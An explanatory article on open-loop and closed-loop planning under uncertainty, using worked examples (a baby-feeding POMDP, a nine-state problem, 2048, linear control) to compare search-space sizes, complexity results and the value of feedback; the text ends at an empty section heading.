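# Open-loop and closed-loop planning under uncertainty with many actions and many agents

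## What open-loop and closed-loop planning are

Planning, in artificial intelligence and control engineering, means using a model of a situation to choose actions before taking them. When a task needs several actions in a row and chance affects the result of each, an open-loop planner chooses a fixed sequence in advance, to be followed whatever happens along the way. A closed-loop planner works out a response to each situation that may arise, so its plan takes future observations into account. The "loop" is the cycle of observing and acting. The best closed-loop plan is never worse than the best open-loop one, but finding it can take far more computation.

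For example, feeding a new baby at fixed hours is an open-loop plan, while feeding the baby when it seems hungry is a closed-loop policy.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually state such problems as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), and a reward function R(s, a). The transition function gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

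Kochenderfer (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, works through a small, complete example about feeding a baby. There are two states, hungry and not hungry, and two actions, feed and wait. If the parent feeds the baby, it is not hungry at the next step. If the parent waits, a hungry baby stays hungry, and a baby that is not hungry becomes hungry with probability 0.1. Each feeding adds −5 to the total reward, and each step of hunger adds −10.

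A planner tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 today if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the planner considers. If it is too short, the planner misses consequences that matter. *Online Planning*, a chapter of the 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* by Mykel Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray, gives the example of a system that warns pilots to climb or descend. With a horizon of 10 seconds, the warnings come only in the last 10 seconds before a possible collision, which compromises safety. Extending the horizon beyond 40 seconds brings no benefit.

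So far the example has assumed that the parent can see whether the baby is hungry. In practice the parent hears crying, which is a noisy sign of hunger. In Kochenderfer's example, a hungry baby cries 80% of the time and a contented one 10%. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds these observation probabilities to the MDP. Since the true state is hidden, the planner keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation.

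Suppose the parent starts with a 0.5 belief that the baby is hungry, and waits. The belief rises to 0.55, because a contented baby may have become hungry. When the baby then cries, weighing 0.55 × 0.8 against 0.45 × 0.1 by Bayes' rule raises the belief to 0.91. The parent feeds the baby, hears nothing for a while, and then hears another cry. This cry raises the belief only to 0.54, because the baby ate recently. The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the decision, so a policy can depend on the belief alone. With a discount factor of 0.9, Kochenderfer finds that the best rule is to feed whenever the belief in hunger exceeds about 0.28.

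### Plans and policies

An open-loop plan with horizon d is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, a_d. Its value U(a₁, …, a_d) is the expected return from taking exactly those actions, averaged over the states that may occur. The open-loop problem is to find the sequence with the highest U. A closed-loop policy π gives an action for each state at each time step. When the state is hidden, it gives an action for each belief or each history of actions and observations.

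Two steps are enough to show how the two problems differ. Leave out discounting, start in state s₁, and write E for the average over the states s₂ that may follow the first action:

- Open-loop: choose a₁ and a₂ to maximise R(s₁, a₁) + E[R(s₂, a₂)]
- Closed-loop: choose a₁ to maximise R(s₁, a₁) + E[max over a₂ of R(s₂, a₂)]

The two problems differ only in the position of the maximum over a₂. In the open-loop problem, the planner must choose one a₂ for every s₂, so it picks the action that does best on average. In the closed-loop problem, the maximum is inside the average, so the planner can choose the best action for each s₂. A policy can ignore the state and reproduce any fixed sequence, so the closed-loop optimum is never below the open-loop one. The two optima are equal when every action has only one possible outcome, and also when one sequence is best whatever the random outcomes are.

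### Three meanings of "open-loop"

The definitions are clear, but the literature uses "open-loop" to describe a way of computing, a way of behaving, and a mixture of the two.

In open-loop search, the planner compares action sequences by their average outcome and does not work out separate responses to the states in between. In open-loop execution, the agent carries out a sequence without observing the resulting states. Neither requires the other. For example, a planner can search over sequences, carry out only the first action of the best one, observe the resulting state, and search again from there. This is open-loop search with replanning, which control engineers call model predictive control. The agent's behaviour is closed-loop because each action depends on the latest observed state, even though each search is open-loop.

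Most planners called "open-loop" in the AI literature are partly closed-loop, because they plan a sequence of actions, execute only the first, and replan after observing the result. Murphy uses "model predictive control" and "open loop planning" as two names for this method. Belzner and Gabor (2017), in *Scalable Multiagent Coordination with Distributed Online Open Loop Planning*, describe a fast inner loop that samples and simulates plans, inside a slower outer loop that senses the current state, plans, and executes one action. Phan, Friedrich and colleagues (2019), in *Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning in Large POMDPs using Thompson Sampling*, propose a planner that selects one action at a time and updates its belief after the observation that follows. Not every definition makes the replanning clear. *Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* (2016) defines open-loop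 control as executing sequences chosen independently of the states visited, which taken literally describes an agent that never observes the state.

Replanning repairs a plan after a surprise, but the planner did not allow for the repair when it chose the earlier actions. *Online Planning* gives an example in which an agent steers around a moving circular obstacle towards a goal, planning ten steps ahead and replanning after each step. The first plans pass to the right of the obstacle, but a few steps later the agent has to switch to the left and use some effort to correct its velocity. It still gets around the obstacle, but a planner with information about the obstacle's direction could have found a better path from the start.

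*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) also distinguishes how a planner searches from what it does after real observations arrive. In its example, an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage on a short route, and the alternative is a safe but costly route. An open-loop planner scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and each plan fails when its passage is blocked. A closed-loop planner can also score "enter, then take whichever passage is open", which raises the value of entering and so changes the first decision as well as the later ones. A planner that scores only fixed sequences may never enter the short route, even if it would replan at the fork.

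Nuijten and de Vries also tested the difference in a maze. The agent moves around a ring of five locations, one of which is the goal. A cue reveals where the goal is, but after visiting the cue the agent lands at a random point on the ring. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, ending at the wrong place can give −1, and a safe exit gives 0.33. They ran a planner that values gaining information, with and without the ability to make later actions depend on later states. The planner solved the maze only when it had that ability; otherwise it could not use the information to reach the goal reliably. They designed the maze to separate the two cases, so the result does not show how often the two differ like this in ordinary problems.

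### Nine states and four plans

A smaller example lets us calculate exactly how much the open-loop planner loses. Murphy takes it from the textbook by Kochenderfer and co-authors, and it was already in Kochenderfer's 2015 book. The problem has nine states and two actions, up and down. The agent starts in s₁ and makes two decisions. Going down always leads to s₄, where either action earns 20. Going up leads to s₂ or s₃ with equal probability. In s₂, going up earns 30 and going down earns nothing. In s₃, these rewards are reversed.

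Two actions at two steps make four open-loop plans. The table sets them beside the best closed-loop policy.

| Choice | Return if "up" would lead to s₂ | Return if "up" would lead to s₃ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then up | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Up, then down | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Down, then up | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Down, then down | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Up, then up in s₂ and down in s₃ | 30 | 30 | 30 |

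The best open-loop plan starts with down and earns 20. The best closed-loop policy starts with up and earns 30 every time. The value of feedback is the expected return of the best closed-loop policy minus that of the best open-loop plan, so in this problem it is 10.

For an agent that has gone up, seeing the new state before choosing again adds 15 points on average, because it guarantees 30 instead of an even chance of 30 or 0. But an open-loop planner can take the safe branch, which gives 20 points, 5 more than the gamble's average without feedback. This reduces the advantage of feedback from 15 points to 10. If the safe branch gave 10, the open-loop planner would gamble and feedback would add the full 15; if it gave 30, feedback would add nothing.

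The open-loop planner has the right model and computes the four averages correctly, but the policy in the last row is not among its options. Replanning after the first step does not help, because that step has already taken the agent down to s₄.

### Bandits and Monte Carlo tree search

A problem with nine states is small enough to write out all the options. For larger problems, planners estimate values by simulation. They need a generative model, which is a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a randomly sampled next state and reward. They also need a way to divide a limited number of simulations among the options.

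The multi-armed bandit problem is the simplest form of that second difficulty. A gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with different and unknown average payouts. Testing an uncertain machine uses a pull that could have gone to the one that looks best so far, but a gambler who stops testing too early may settle on the wrong machine. In MDP terms, a bandit is a problem with a single state, so actions affect rewards but never change the state.

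Two rules for choosing the next arm matter for planning. UCB1 (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound") adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff so far and picks the highest total:

average payoff + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of pulls, n is the number of pulls of this arm, and c is a constant that sets how strongly to favour exploration. An arm with few pulls gets a large bonus. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean payoff, draws one random value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. Arms with little data have wide distributions, so the method still picks them sometimes.

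Monte Carlo tree search applies a bandit rule at every decision point in a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts at the current state and goes through four steps:

1. Selection. The planner moves down the existing tree, choosing an action at each node by the bandit rule and asking the generative model for the next state.
2. Expansion. On reaching a situation the tree does not yet contain, it adds a new node.
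3. Rollout. From there it plays on with a simple default policy, often random moves, to estimate how good the situation is.
4. Backup. It adds up the rewards and uses the total to update the visit counts and averages of the actions taken on the way down.

When the simulation budget runs out, the planner carries out the action at the root with the highest average.

*Online Planning* illustrates these steps with 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles and a new tile then appears at random. After one simulation of each action, the estimates are 72 for left, 44 for down, 36 for right and 88 for up. Each action has been tried once, so the exploration bonuses are equal and the planner simulates up again because it has the highest estimate. The second rollout yields 44, which lowers the average for up to 66. With the chapter's setting of c = 100, the UCB1 scores are then about 199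 for left, 171 for down, 163 for right and 156 for up, so the planner simulates left next, even though up had the highest first result.

### Where the tree branches

In the second trial of up in 2048, the random tile appeared in a different place, so the search made a new node for the resulting board. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search is closed-loop because it branches on each action and then on each outcome of that action, so every outcome has its own counts, averages and, eventually, best next action. The chapter's picture of the 2048 tree is still shallow after 100 simulations because each action leads to so many different boards. In a partially observed problem the state is hidden, so the tree branches on observations instead. POMCP, a widely used closed-loop planner for POMDPs, draws a starting state from the current belief for each simulation and gives every history of actions and observations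 its own node.

An open-loop tree branches on actions alone. Each node represents the sequence of actions taken so far. Every state that could result shares that node, so no single state labels any node below the root (Lecarpentier et al., 2018, *Open Loop Execution of Tree-Search Algorithms, extended version*). The search still accounts for chance, because the generative model samples a new state at every step and those samples determine the rewards. The planner records the rewards by action sequence, without separating them by state.

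When either search tries the action up at the start of the nine-state problem, the generative model returns s₂ in about half the simulations and s₃ in the rest. The closed-loop tree has a separate node for each state. At the s₂ node, up averages 30 and down averages 0, and at the s₃ node the averages are reversed. The bandit rule at each node comes to favour the action that averages 30, so the estimate for going up at the start climbs towards 30. The open-loop tree merges the two nodes into one. Either action there returns 30 about half the time and 0 otherwise, so both averages settle near 15 and the search chooses down at the start. More simulations only bring those averages closer to 15. Phan and colleagues state more generally that open-loop search usually converges to a suboptimal answer in problems with random outcomes, because it optimises the value of merged nodes and ignores the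 values of the separate beliefs inside them.

Phan and colleagues' planner merges more than an open-loop tree does. It uses a stack of bandits, one for each time step, instead of a tree. In the nine-state problem, its second bandit would pool the results of going up at the second step whether the first action was up or down, while the open-loop tree keeps those two cases separate.

When every action has exactly one outcome, the action sequence determines the state, so open-loop and closed-loop trees are the same. *Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* notes that classic closed-loop tree search is efficient in this case. With random outcomes, the closed-loop tree has to spread its simulations over many more nodes than the open-loop tree. Lecarpentier and colleagues argue that taking the first action of the best open-loop plan and then replanning is suboptimal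 in theory but can compete with closed-loop methods in practice while needing fewer samples. Phan and colleagues expect this to hold when the problem is too large for the available time or memory, because the open-loop planner has a much smaller space to explore.

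## Counting what each method has to search

Four numbers determine how much smaller the open-loop search space is: the number of actions available at each step (A), the number of steps in the horizon (h), the number of states (|S|), and the outcome branching (B), the number of different states or observations that can follow one action.

### Sequences, trees and policies

An open-loop planner picks one of A actions at each of h steps, so it has A^h sequences to choose from. In a closed-loop tree, each step multiplies the number of branches by AB, so it has (AB)^h leaves.

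A deterministic policy needs an action for the start, one for each of the B outcomes of the first step, one for each of the B² pairs of outcomes after two steps, and so on. That makes 1 + B + … + B^(h−1) = (B^h − 1)/(B − 1) decision points. With A choices at each, there are A^((B^h − 1)/(B − 1)) policies.

With 4 actions, 3 possible outcomes per action and 5 steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 action sequences, and the full tree has 12⁵ = 248,832 leaves. A closed-loop policy has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 decision points, so there are 4¹²¹ policies, or about 7 × 10⁷². A planner doesn't have to check each policy. It can work back from the leaves and pick the best action at each node separately, so its work grows with the size of the tree.

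| Actions | Outcomes | Steps | Open-loop sequences | Closed-loop leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1,024 | 248,832 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 1,024 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 40 | 3 | 5 | 102,400,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ |

Multiplying the number of outcomes by ten makes the closed-loop tree 100,000 times larger but doesn't change the number of open-loop action sequences. Multiplying the number of actions by ten makes both 100,000 times larger. Open-loop search therefore avoids outcome branching but not action branching, the growth from having A choices at every step.

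The number of sequences understates the work, because the planner also needs the average return of each one. With 3 outcomes at each of 5 steps, a sequence can unfold in 3⁵ = 243 ways. Computing the averages exactly for all 1,024 sequences therefore takes 248,832 calculations, the same as the number of leaves in the closed-loop tree. Estimating the averages by simulation can reduce this work. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, shows that about 531 simulations per sequence are enough to put all 1,024 estimates within 0.1 of the true averages with 95% probability. That is more than 243, so simulation saves nothing at this size. With 10 steps, each sequence can unfold in 59,049 ways, but 878 simulations per sequence are enough for the same guarantee.

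### When states recur

Different histories often lead to the same state, but the count of leaves includes each history separately. For example, a baby that has just eaten is not hungry, whatever happened an hour ago. In an MDP, the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on the history that led there, so the planner has to work it out only once for each state.

Dynamic programming does this by starting from the end. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) describes value iteration, which finds the best return for a one-step horizon, uses it to find the best return for two steps, and so on. In a version of the baby example without discounting, where the parent can see whether the baby is hungry, waiting is best in both states with one step left. The values are −10 for hungry and 0 for not hungry. With two steps left, the parent should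 feed a hungry baby, because feeding gives −15 and waiting gives −20. If the baby is not hungry, the parent should wait, because waiting gives 0.1 × (−10) = −1 and feeding gives −5. With three steps left, the same calculation gives −16 for hungry and −2.4 for not hungry.

In the baby problem, each extra step adds four entries to the table, one for every pair of state and action, so a horizon of 20 takes 80 entries, compared with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 open-loop sequences. In general the table has |S| × A × h entries, and each entry is an average over at most |S| next states. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) therefore gives the running time as O(K⁴) when the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon are each at most K, which means it grows no faster than the fourth power of K.

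An open-loop planner cannot use the same shortcut. The value of −2.4 for a contented baby with three steps left assumes that the planner feeds the baby at the second step only if it has become hungry. A fixed sequence has to take the same action whether or not the baby is hungry, and the best such sequence, waiting three times, earns −2.9. Whether feeding at the second step is worthwhile depends on how likely hunger is by then, which depends on the earlier action, so the planner cannot choose the later actions first, state by state.

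### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory describes how the work grows in the worst case as problems get larger. To turn planning into a yes-or-no question, researchers set a threshold and ask whether any policy earns at least that much. Four classes of problem matter here:

- P: a computer can find the answer in time polynomial in the size of the input.
- NP: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
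- PSPACE: a computer can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: the counterpart of NP in which writing down and checking a solution may take exponential time.

A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. Complete problems are therefore among the hardest in their class.

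| What the planner observes while acting | Complexity of finite-horizon planning |
|---|---|
| The full state | P-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| Partial or noisy observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, each with its own partial observations | NEXP-complete |

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) established the results for a single planner. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) added the result for several agents, which assumes a horizon shorter than the number of states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) analysed many more combinations and found that the difficulty also depends on the type of policy and on how compactly the input describes the problem.

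*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) spells out the usual convention, in which the input lists every transition, observation and reward in tables and gives the horizon in unary, so a horizon of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols. In ordinary digits, a horizon of one million takes only seven symbols, but dynamic programming still has to make a million passes. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) settled a question open since 1987 by proving that with the horizon in binary, even fully observed planning is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it takes exponential time in the worst case. The choice of encoding makes little difference for a planner that looks tens of steps ahead.

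The NP and PSPACE results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm only if those classes are larger than P. P versus NP was still unsolved in late November 2026 (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026). The result for several agents holds unconditionally because P and NEXP are provably different.

Planning is harder under partial observation than under full observation because the planner may need the whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Dobson and colleagues show that finding good approximate plans takes much less computation when observations are informative. They call a problem ρ-decodable if some rule can guess the state from the current observation alone and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. In the baby example, guessing "hungry" after a cry and "not hungry" after silence is right 80% of the time for a hungry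 baby and 90% for a contented one, so ρ is at least 0.8. The chance of three wrong guesses in a row is then at most 0.2³, or 0.8%.

The planner never learns which guess was right, but it can keep a probability distribution over when the last correct one occurred, together with a short recent history. This reduces the running time to quasipolynomial, with an exponent that grows only with the logarithm of the horizon and of the required accuracy. Dobson and colleagues also cite an argument that no algorithm can do much better. That argument assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long satisfiability problems take to solve. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*, so the argument no longer rules out a faster method.

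With several agents, the planner can no longer treat each node separately. The best action for one agent after a given history depends on what the others will do, and they are responding to observations it has not seen. The planner therefore has to choose the agents' policies together. In the example with 4 actions, 3 observations and 5 steps, two agents have about 5 × 10¹⁴⁵ pairs of policies. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, point out that removing all the agents' sensors, which limits the team to open-loop plans, lowers the complexity from NEXP to NP, though they would expect the team to get less reward.

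### When the fixed sequence is harder to find

For a single agent in a small, fully observed problem, dropping feedback instead makes planning harder. The best policy can be found in polynomial time, but finding the best fixed sequence of actions is NP-complete.

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) prove this in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* by turning a satisfiability puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y" and "not x", and the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. In the planning version, one clause is first picked at random. The agent then sets the variables one at a time and reaches the goal if its settings satisfy that clause.

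An agent that sees the clause can always satisfy it by setting x to true if the clause is "x or y" and to false if it is "not x". A fixed sequence must work for whichever clause chance picks, so it always succeeds only if it satisfies both clauses, here by setting x to false and y to true. If the clauses are instead "x" and "not x", which contradict each other, an agent that sees the clause still always succeeds, but the best fixed sequence succeeds half the time.

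With 50 variables and 200 clauses, Littman and colleagues' construction has 20,403 states, 102 actions and 52 steps. Dynamic programming needs a table of about 108 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, ways to set the variables. Good solvers avoid trying them all, and Dobson and colleagues note that many problems that are NP-hard in the worst case have enough structure in practice to be solved efficiently. Still, when a planner can list the states and observe them while acting, the amount of computation is a poor reason to give up feedback.

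Only the choice of clause is random, and every later step is deterministic. Bovy and colleagues confirm that planning without observations stays NP-hard with deterministic transitions when the starting state is hidden. They also prove that planning is NP-complete when the agent sees the true state with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise sees nothing. Because the agent might never see the state, the best policy has to include a good blind sequence of actions.

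The comparison changes when there are too many states to list. Littman and colleagues illustrate a compact description with a sandcastle problem, in which two yes-or-no variables, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, give four states. Forty such variables would give about 10¹² states, but the description would still be short. Deciding whether a good enough policy exists for a problem described this way is EXP-complete, and therefore provably intractable. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

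Finding a good fixed sequence of limited length is NP^PP-complete, and NP^PP lies within PSPACE. The planner has to guess a sequence and then calculate its probability of success, which is hard because so many states can occur along the way. A fixed sequence is therefore harder to find than a closed-loop policy when the input lists the states, but probably easier when the input describes them compactly.

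### Sparse sampling

A planner that cannot list the states can still simulate. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a closed-loop planner with a generative model can choose near-optimal actions at a cost that does not depend on the number of states. Their method builds a small random part of the full tree:

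1. From the current state, call the generative model C times for each action, which gives C sampled next states per action.
2. Do the same from every sampled state, down to a fixed depth H, and give the states at the bottom a value of zero.
3. Work back up. At each state, estimate an action's value as its reward plus the discounted average value of its C samples, and keep the highest estimate.
4. Carry out the best action at the root, observe the new state and start again.

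The search tree has on the order of (AC)^H nodes. C replaces the outcome branching B, so an action may have a million possible outcomes, or infinitely many, without enlarging the tree. A few samples can estimate the average value of these outcomes well, even though they describe the full distribution badly, and the planner needs only the average.

However, the guarantee requires a vast amount of computation. Suppose there are four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, so that no policy can earn more than 10, and the planner may fall short of the optimum by at most 1. Kearns and colleagues' formulas then give a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples of every action at every node, which makes a tree with about 10⁸⁹⁷ leaves. Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. This reduces the running time to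 its square root, which would still be about 10⁴⁴⁸. In practice, a planner would choose C and H to fit its simulation budget and give up the guarantee. It could also replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with rough estimates of the states' values.

Recurring states can shrink the search here too. If the planner merges copies of the same state at the same depth, and only N₀ states are reachable, each depth has at most N₀ states and the tree's size is of order N₀ × H. If every action has one outcome, the merged tree has at most about A^H nodes, which is the number of open-loop sequences.

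Kearns and colleagues also proved that some exponential growth in simulator calls is unavoidable. Their example is a tree of depth H with two actions at every node and a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. A planner that knows the problem only through a generative model needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls to find that leaf. At depth 20, there are 1,048,576 leaves. Every action has exactly one outcome, so the difficulty comes entirely from action branching, which open-loop search does not reduce.

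### Which number makes the problem large?

These counts give a quick way to check whether open-loop search would make a particular problem easier:

1. Multiply |S| × A × h. If the agent can see the state and a table of that size is manageable, use dynamic programming. It gives the best closed-loop policy, so there is nothing to gain from open-loop search.
2. Otherwise, compare (AB)^h with A^h. If the first is far beyond the simulation budget and the second is within reach, outcomes are what make the problem large, and open-loop search removes that part.
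3. If A^h is also far too large, the trouble lies in the number of actions or the length of the horizon, and open-loop search removes neither.

The baby problem stops at the first step because it has only two states. 2048 has far too many boards to list. With eight empty squares and two kinds of new tile, each of the four moves can have 16 outcomes. If this held for five moves, the closed-loop tree would have 64⁵, or about 1.1 billion, leaves, while an open-loop planner would compare 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. Over five steps, that makes about 9 × 10³⁴ sequences, even if no outcome is random. An open-loop planner would therefore also need to consider fewer joint actions or a shorter horizon.

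## Estimating what feedback is worth

When a problem has too many states to list, closed-loop planning can take far more computation than open-loop planning. The extra computation is worthwhile only if feedback increases the return enough. The increase can range from nothing to many times the open-loop return, but a few calculations or simulations can often narrow that range before anyone builds a closed-loop planner.

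### When is feedback worth nothing?

The value of feedback is V_closed − V_open, where V_closed is the expected return of the best closed-loop policy and V_open is that of the best open-loop plan. In the nine-state problem, this difference was 10. If a problem has costs instead of rewards, the value of feedback is the best open-loop cost minus the best closed-loop cost.

The value of feedback is never negative when comparing the best plan of each kind, because a closed-loop policy can always reproduce the best open-loop plan. But a closed-loop search that runs out of simulations can return a worse result than an open-loop search would.

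Feedback is worth nothing when the planner can predict everything it would observe, which requires both a known starting state and deterministic dynamics. In the satisfiability puzzle, every step after the random choice of clause was deterministic, but seeing the clause still helped because the planner didn't know it in advance. Feedback is also worth nothing when the same sequence of actions is best whatever happens. For example, a van on a road with no turnings may meet random delays, but they never change what the driver should do next.

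Lecture slides from MIT (2015) show how feedback can help in a two-game chess match. In each game the player can play timidly, which leads to a draw or a loss, or boldly, which leads to a win or a loss. Suppose that timid play draws 90% of the time, bold play wins 45% of the time, and a tied match goes to a deciding game that only bold play can win. A player who fixes both styles in advance wins the match at most 42.5% of the time. A player who plays timidly only when ahead wins 53.7% of the time. Seeing the score lets this player protect a lead, and so win the match more often than not despite being more likely to lose than to win any single game.

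### How noise builds up

The effect of random disturbances is easiest to calculate in a system with one number as its state:

x′ = ax + u + w

Here x is the distance from a target, u is the agent's correction, and w is a random push with mean 0 and variance 1. The system starts at x = 0. The agent incurs a penalty of x² after each step, and no penalty for corrections.

An agent that sees x can choose u = −ax. This cancels what remains of the earlier pushes, so x′ = w and the expected cost is 1 per step, or 10 over ten steps. No policy can do better, because each push arrives after the agent has chosen its correction.

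A fixed sequence of corrections can shift the average of x but not its variance. The expected value of x² is the square of the average plus the variance, so the best open-loop plan keeps the average at zero by making no corrections. With a = 1, every push stays in the system at full size, so the variance grows by 1 each step. Over ten steps, the total cost is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. The value of feedback is therefore 45.

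With a = 0.5, the effect of each push halves at every step, so its contribution to the variance falls to a quarter each time. The variance approaches 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.33. The long-run cost per step is therefore about 1.33 for the open-loop plan and 1 with feedback.

| a | Feedback, ten steps | Best open-loop plan, ten steps | Open-loop cost per step in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.9 | 1.33 |
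| 0.9 | 10 | 32.9 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 10 | 55 | grows in proportion to time |
| 1.2 | 10 | 255 | grows exponentially |

When a is between −1 and 1, disturbances fade by themselves, so feedback saves only the cost of the part that would have lingered, which is a²/(1 − a²) per step in the long run. When a = 1, disturbances never fade, and the gap grows with the square of the horizon, from 45 over ten steps to 190 over twenty. When a is above 1, the system is unstable and disturbances grow. An agent with feedback removes each disturbance after one step. Without feedback, when a = 1.2, the first disturbance grows to more than five times its original size by the tenth step and adds nearly 27 times as much to the cost of that step as it did to the first.

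These figures assume that the agent sees the state exactly. Noisy sensors reduce the saving from feedback, but they don't necessarily stop it growing. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, the total saving grows linearly with time in the classical linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, which has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. In that problem, however, the sensors work equally well whatever the agent does.

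### When actions affect what the agent sees

Maynard-Zhang and colleagues then drop that assumption. In their model, the state follows x′ = Ax + Bu + w, with A between −1 and 1, and the agent observes

y = uCx + z

where z is measurement noise with variance σ². The action u multiplies the signal, much as a louder sonar ping returns a clearer echo. If the agent does nothing, y is pure noise. The agent pays Qx² + Ru² + 2Sxu at each step, so strong actions may be costly as well as informative.

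The comparison covers three policies. The open-loop policy fixes all its actions in advance. The certainty-equivalent policy estimates the state from past observations and then acts as though the estimate were exact. The optimal policy also accounts for how each action will affect later observations. In the classical problem, the certainty-equivalent policy is optimal, but here it can perform poorly. If the state x were known, the best action would be Kx for some fixed number K, so the policy chooses K times its estimate. When the estimate is close to zero, the action is small and the next observation provides little information about the state.

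An information-strength parameter measures how serious this is:

q = A²K²C²Σ̄² / σ²

Σ̄ is the long-run variance of the state without observations. A high q means the certainty-equivalent policy's ordinary actions produce informative readings. The average square of a small estimate is multiplied by about D² + q at each step, where D = A + BK. If this factor is below 1, the estimate shrinks towards zero, the actions shrink with it, and the agent gradually stops learning about the state.

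Four thresholds separate the possible outcomes:

- q₁ = (1 − A²)(K²/Q)(R − S²/Q)
- q₂ = (1 − A²)(1 − D²) / (2(1 − AD))
- q₃ = 1 − D²
- q₄ = 2e^γ − D², where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant

Maynard-Zhang and colleagues simulate a system with A = 0.8, S = 0, and the other coefficients and the variance of w equal to 1. Its thresholds are about 0.08, 0.22, 0.89 and 3.45. The table also gives these thresholds as levels of measurement noise. "Bounded" means the total saving over the open-loop policy never exceeds some fixed amount, however long the system runs, and "linear" means it grows in proportion to time.

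| q | Noise variance σ² in the example | Saving from the optimal policy | Saving from the certainty-equivalent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Above 13.7 | Bounded | Bounded |
| 0.08 to 0.22 | 4.8 to 13.7 | Not settled | Bounded |
| 0.22 to 0.89 | 1.2 to 4.8 | Linear | Bounded |
| 0.89 to 3.45 | 0.31 to 1.2 | Linear | Not settled |
| Above 3.45 | Below 0.31 | Linear | Linear |

Below q₁, the observations are so poor that improving them is not worthwhile. No policy can save more than a fixed total, so the saving per step approaches zero over a long run, and an open-loop plan is nearly as good as any other.

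Above q₄, the certainty-equivalent policy keeps getting information from its own actions. This requires both D and the initial estimate to be nonzero. If the initial estimate is exactly zero, the policy never acts, so it gets no information and does exactly as well as the open-loop policy, even with an excellent sensor.

Between q₂ and q₃, feedback is valuable, but the agent has to seek out information to benefit from it. At q = 0.5, the average square of a small estimate falls by nearly 40% per step, so the certainty-equivalent policy soon behaves much like the open-loop one. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues construct a probing policy that usually takes the certainty-equivalent action but adds a small extra amount when the estimate is close to zero, uncertainty is close to its open-loop level, and the agent has not probed recently.

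A probe increases the immediate loss but reduces later loss in two ways. First, it produces an informative observation. With q = 0.3 in the same example, the formulas in their proof imply that the observation from a very small probe reduces later loss by about 83% of the immediate increase. Second, the probe moves the estimate away from zero, so the next few ordinary actions are larger and produce useful observations of their own. Over five steps, the total reduction from both effects is about 1.5 times the immediate increase.

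The simulations follow this pattern. Over 800 steps, with 2,000 runs for each policy, probing begins to beat open-loop control around q₂, and the certainty-equivalent policy only around q₄. The two policies perform about equally well at high q, but at low q probing hurts performance more than it helps. A system with three state variables behaved similarly, although the proofs cover only systems with one.

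Replanning from the latest estimate may not capture the full value of feedback, because a search over fixed action sequences does not count the benefit of actions that make later observations more informative.

### Limits on the ratio

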